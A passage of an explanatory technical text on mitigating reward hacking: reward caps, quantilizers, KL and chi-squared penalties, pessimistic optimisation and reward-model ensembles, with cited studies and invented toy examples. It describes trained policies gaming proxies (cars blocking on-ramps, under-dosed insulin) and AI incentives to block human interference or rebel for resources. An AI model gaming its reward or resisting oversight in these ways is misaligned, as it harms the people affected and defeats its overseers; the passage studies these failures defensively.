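In the frozen lake example, a cap of 6 gives the careful and reckless replies the same reward, so a pure maximiser could choose either. Adding a KL penalty, however weak, keeps the two replies at their original ratio of 60 to 1, so the reckless reply never appears more than 1.6% of the time. As the penalty weakens, the policy approaches a 0.61-quantilizer, and its average true value approaches 7.7. With a cap of 7, the reckless reply again earns more than the careful one and dominates as the penalty weakens. A designer therefore has to set the cap no higher than the score of a genuinely good reply, which requires some idea of what that score is.

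Where the cap applies also matters. Each of the silent teacher's ratings already had a maximum of 1, but their sum was uncapped. With the invented figures for that experiment, capping the total at 5.4 would have given silence and helpful conversation the same reward. A KL penalty would then have favoured helpful conversation because it was closer to the base policy.

A cap on reward doesn't prevent exploits that score below it. A maximiser with capped reward also still has a reason to make that reward more secure, as Cohen's agent does by protecting against comets, and it might do so by preventing human interference. A 0.1-quantilizer whose base policy consists of ordinary plans would rarely choose such a plan, even with the same reward.

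Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a gradual version of the cap, in which each additional unit of resources is worth less to an AI than the one before. Such an AI would take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. Unlike a quantilizer, it still maximises expected utility. The aim is that if the AI turns out to have the wrong goals, people could offer it a modest but reliable payment that it would prefer to a risky rebellion.

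Suppose a successful rebellion would bring an AI a million units of resources, and people offer it 10,000 not to rebel. If the AI values resources in proportion to their amount, it prefers to rebel when its chance of success exceeds 1%. If it values them by their square root, the threshold is 10%. If it places no value on resources beyond 10,000 units, it prefers to rebel only when rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to keep the agreement, so its choice depends on how much it trusts them.

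## Optimising against the worst plausible reward

Taylor's theorem gives the policy with the best worst case when a designer knows only the base policy's average hidden cost. Designers often have more evidence, such as people's comparisons, a few expert judgements or a rough idea of the proxy's accuracy. Many rewards may fit this evidence. A pessimistic designer keeps them all and picks the policy whose lowest score across the set is highest. The pessimistic imitator applies a similar idea to models of a demonstrator.

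Suppose a company's records fit three accounts of what students want from an AI teacher. The scores are invented.

| Policy | Students want to learn | Students want encouragement | Students want a quick answer | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain each mistake | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Praise everything | −10 | 30 | 4 | 8 | −10 |
| Give a short stock reply | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A designer who maximises the average chooses praise, because the 30 outweighs the −10. A pessimist chooses to explain mistakes.

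The pessimist's choice depends on where each reward has its zero. Subtracting 20 from every score in the encouragement column wouldn't change which policy has the highest average, but it would make praise the pessimist's choice. This matters for learned rewards because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't determine the zero.

### One overrated policy is enough

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, studied how to choose a policy from a fixed set of data. They began with a bound that applies to any proxy. If π* is the best policy under the true objective and π̂ is the policy with the highest proxy score, then

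J_true(π*) − J_true(π̂) ≤ A + B

A = min over π of { [J_true(π*) − J_true(π)] + [J_true(π) − J_proxy(π)] }

B = max over π of { J_proxy(π) − J_true(π) }

A is small if there is at least one good policy that the proxy doesn't badly underrate, but B is small only if the proxy doesn't badly overrate any policy. Overrating a single bad policy can therefore do great harm, even though underrating nearly every good one can do little.

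In the frozen lake example, B is 19, the amount by which the proxy overrates the reckless reply. J_true(π) cancels out of A, so A is the best true value minus the highest proxy score, or 8 − 9 = −1. The bound is therefore 18, which is exactly what the reward-optimal policy loses.

Stronger optimisation can reach more policies, which can lower A but can only raise B. If the proxy's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the largest overestimate averages about 1.5 among ten policies, 3.2 among a thousand and 4.9 among a million. Buckman and colleagues add that most tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and few good ones, so a policy that ranks first because it was overestimated is probably bad. Even unlimited data from an excellent policy wouldn't prevent this, because the data would contain little information about the other policies.

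Their remedy is to subtract α times each policy's uncertainty from its estimated value. In the resulting bound on the loss, the uncertainty of a good policy is multiplied by 1 + α, and that of the most uncertain policy by 1 − α. Suppose a designer knows the value of a near-best policy to within 0.1, but the value of the most uncertain policy only to within 5. Uncertainty then adds 5.1 to the possible loss when α is 0, but only 0.2 when α is 1.

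A simpler method penalises a policy for its distance from the policy that produced the data, much as RLHF's KL penalty does. Buckman and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming the greatest possible uncertainty about unfamiliar behaviour. The penalty remains even when the data leave no uncertainty, so it can keep a policy from reaching the optimum however much data there is. They tested the method on four simplified Atari games. It usually matched or improved on imitation, but in Freeway it barely improved on imitation even where ordinary training came close to the optimum.

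### When to stop training

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) work out when to stop optimising a proxy if the designer knows roughly how wrong it is. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and summing the results gives the expected return. A policy is therefore a point in space, a reward is a direction, and training moves the point as far as possible in the proxy's direction.

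The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures how much they disagree, once we ignore directions in which no policy can move. At 0° they rank all policies identically. Below 90°, moving straight in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. But the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and when training reaches a face, it has to move along that face in a new direction, which may lower the true reward.

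Suppose the designer is confident that the angle is at most θ. A step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction is then within 90° of every possible true reward, so it can't lower any of them. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

[J_proxy(πᵢ₊₁) − J_proxy(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin θ × ‖R_proxy‖

Here η is the occupancy measure, the left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, and ‖R_proxy‖ is the most that any step could gain per unit. Training stops when the rate of gain falls below half its maximum if θ is 30°, or below 87% of its maximum if θ is 60°. This rule needs only a limit on the angle, whereas HedgeTune needs a sample of replies with true scores.

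Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments such as grid worlds, using proxies that blended the true reward with a random one. Ordinary optimisation first raised and then lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments. Early stopping prevented this drop every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of environment. The losses are large because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising.

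Designers don't choose proxies at random, so the 19.3% isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The rule also gives no protection if the true angle is larger than θ, and the result can then be as bad as that of ordinary optimisation.

### Several reward models instead of one

When the reward is learned, a designer can approximate the set of plausible rewards by training several reward models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus λ times the variance.

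Suppose the models score one reply 2, 2, 2, 3 and 11, and all score another reply 3. The first reply has the higher average, 4, but its lowest score is 2, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 reduces its average to −2.2. Averaging therefore selects the first reply, which one model may have badly overrated, while both pessimistic methods select the second.

The researchers followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judges. In some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The pessimistic methods did not overoptimise with up to 12,500 samples, but averaging did when the labels were noisy.

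Under reinforcement learning, pessimism reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the rest without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model doesn't share the error. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this on human preference data by pretraining five language models at each of three sizes and making five reward models from each. The reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they disagreed more as optimisation continued, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. Ensembles drawn from different runs worked better than those from a single run. In one summarisation test with best-of-n sampling,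 an ensemble from different runs won 90% of comparisons with the starting model, against 87.3% for an ensemble from one run and 85.3% for a single reward model.

Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. About 8% of the replies in the preference data were in list form, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of replies were. Summaries doubled in length, but when the reward was for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimisation can move outputs so far from the training data that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The models then agree, so the ensemble appears confident in a wrong estimate.

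Later researchers have tried to reduce the computing power that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some give one shared network several output layers, and others average the parameters of several reward models. Sharing more of the network saves computing power, but it probably makes shared errors more likely.

### Penalising unfamiliar situations

In *Correlated Proxies*, the only evidence about the true reward is its correlation r with the proxy on the base policy's behaviour. In one of the paper's examples of reward hacking, a few self-driving cars share a simulated road with human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is shorter commutes, and the two are correlated in ordinary traffic. The cars trained to maximise the proxy blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this,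 so the correlation in ordinary traffic did not reveal this problem.

A penalty on unusual actions can miss this kind of failure. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore penalises changes in the occupancy measure, which covers the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. It proves that

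true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ G − √(1 − r²) × √χ² ]

where G is the gain in proxy reward over the base policy. Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the new policy's average of μ/μ₀ − 1, where μ and μ₀ are how often the new and base policies reach a given situation and action. Because χ² uses this ratio instead of its logarithm, it punishes rare exploits much more heavily than KL divergence does. A policy that always gives a one-in-a-million reply has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats and a χ² of nearly a million.

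This condition for a guaranteed gain has the same form as the early stopping rule and differs only in the measure of distance. If r is the cosine of an angle θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ, and the gain is guaranteed when G/√χ² exceeds sin θ.

In the insulin simulation, the base policy scored −72,600 on patient health, and training on the proxy without a penalty lowered this to −599,000. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73,400, no better than the base policy. The χ² penalty on situations and actions gave −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. For a chatbot that gives single replies, penalising actions alone is equivalent to penalising situations and actions together, and χ² scored only slightly higher than KL (16.94 against 16.81, from a base of 16.37). The researchers chose the strength of each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually couldn't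 do.

### Every reward with the same correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimises the policy directly for the worst case among rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. In the frozen lake example, suppose the designer knows the true reward's average and spread under the base policy, and its correlation of 0.58 with the proxy. With three possible replies, exactly two rewards match these values.

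| Reply | Proxy reward | True reward | The other reward that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6 | 8 | 6.2 |
| Vague | 4 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Reckless | 9 | −10 | 33.9 |

The reckless reply averages about 12 across the two rewards, and the careful one about 7. In the worst case, the reckless reply is worth −10 and the careful one 6.2, so a pessimist who must always give the same reply chooses the careful one.

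If policies may randomise, however, the one with the best worst case gives the reckless reply 4% of the time. It is worth about 7.3 under either reward, but it gives the reckless reply four times as often as the base policy does, in case that reply is wonderful. Pessimism over a set of rewards isn't the same as ordinary caution, and including an implausible reward in the set can make a policy less safe.

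In general, the paper finds that the worst-case gain over the base policy, in standard deviations, is

r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

and trains a policy to maximise this. The table compares it with the penalty from *Correlated Proxies*. Gains in true reward over the base policy are in each task's own units. Worst cases are in standard deviations and leave out situations that the researchers identified as new to the base policy.

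| Task | True gain, earlier penalty | True gain, robust method | Worst case, earlier penalty | Worst case, robust method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 338 | 254 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic response | −0.8 | 1.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Insulin dosing | 30,000 | 31,500 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 3.1 | 2.3 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 0.54 | 0.35 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

The robust method has the better worst case in all five tasks, as expected, since it was trained on that measure. But its true reward is lower in three of them. In the chatbot task, an ensemble of reward models gained only 0.15.

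The researchers scaled the rewards so that the base policy scores 0 under every reward in the set. All the worst cases in the table are negative, so by this measure keeping the base policy would have been safer. An ideal optimiser would never score below 0, since it could always return to the base policy. The negative scores must therefore come from imperfect training, which relies on a second neural network to estimate how far the policy has moved. The researchers suspect that this network misses some rare situations.

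Restricting the set of rewards helped. A second version of the method assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. Its worst cases over this smaller set were 0.20 for traffic and 0.65 for pandemic response, both better than the base policy. But they fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the researchers used the features of the true reward, which include commuting time and the political cost of restrictions.

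### The price of pessimism

Pessimism can be excessive because it ignores how likely each reward is, so a far-fetched reward can determine the choice alone. One alternative is to minimise the largest regret, which is the furthest a policy could fall short of the best score under any reward in the set. But this isn't reliably safer. In the AI teacher example, explaining mistakes could fall 25 points short and praise could fall at most 17 points short, so this rule chooses praise.

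The guarantees also depend on the set containing the true reward, so the robust method needs a well-chosen r. On the tomato task, training with r = 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, compared with 5.96 for the base policy, but r = 0.1 gave only 0.13 and r = 0.7 gave 0.16. The paper recommends a moderate r when the designer has no better information, but the best value for insulin dosing was 0.8.

The paper also suggests estimating r from a sample of the base policy's behaviour for which the true reward is known. In the frozen lake example, a sample of fifty replies would probably miss the reckless reply and contain only the careful and vague ones. With only two kinds of reply, the estimated correlation would be exactly 1, so the penalty would disappear. The policy that always gives the reckless reply would then appear to have the best guarantee.
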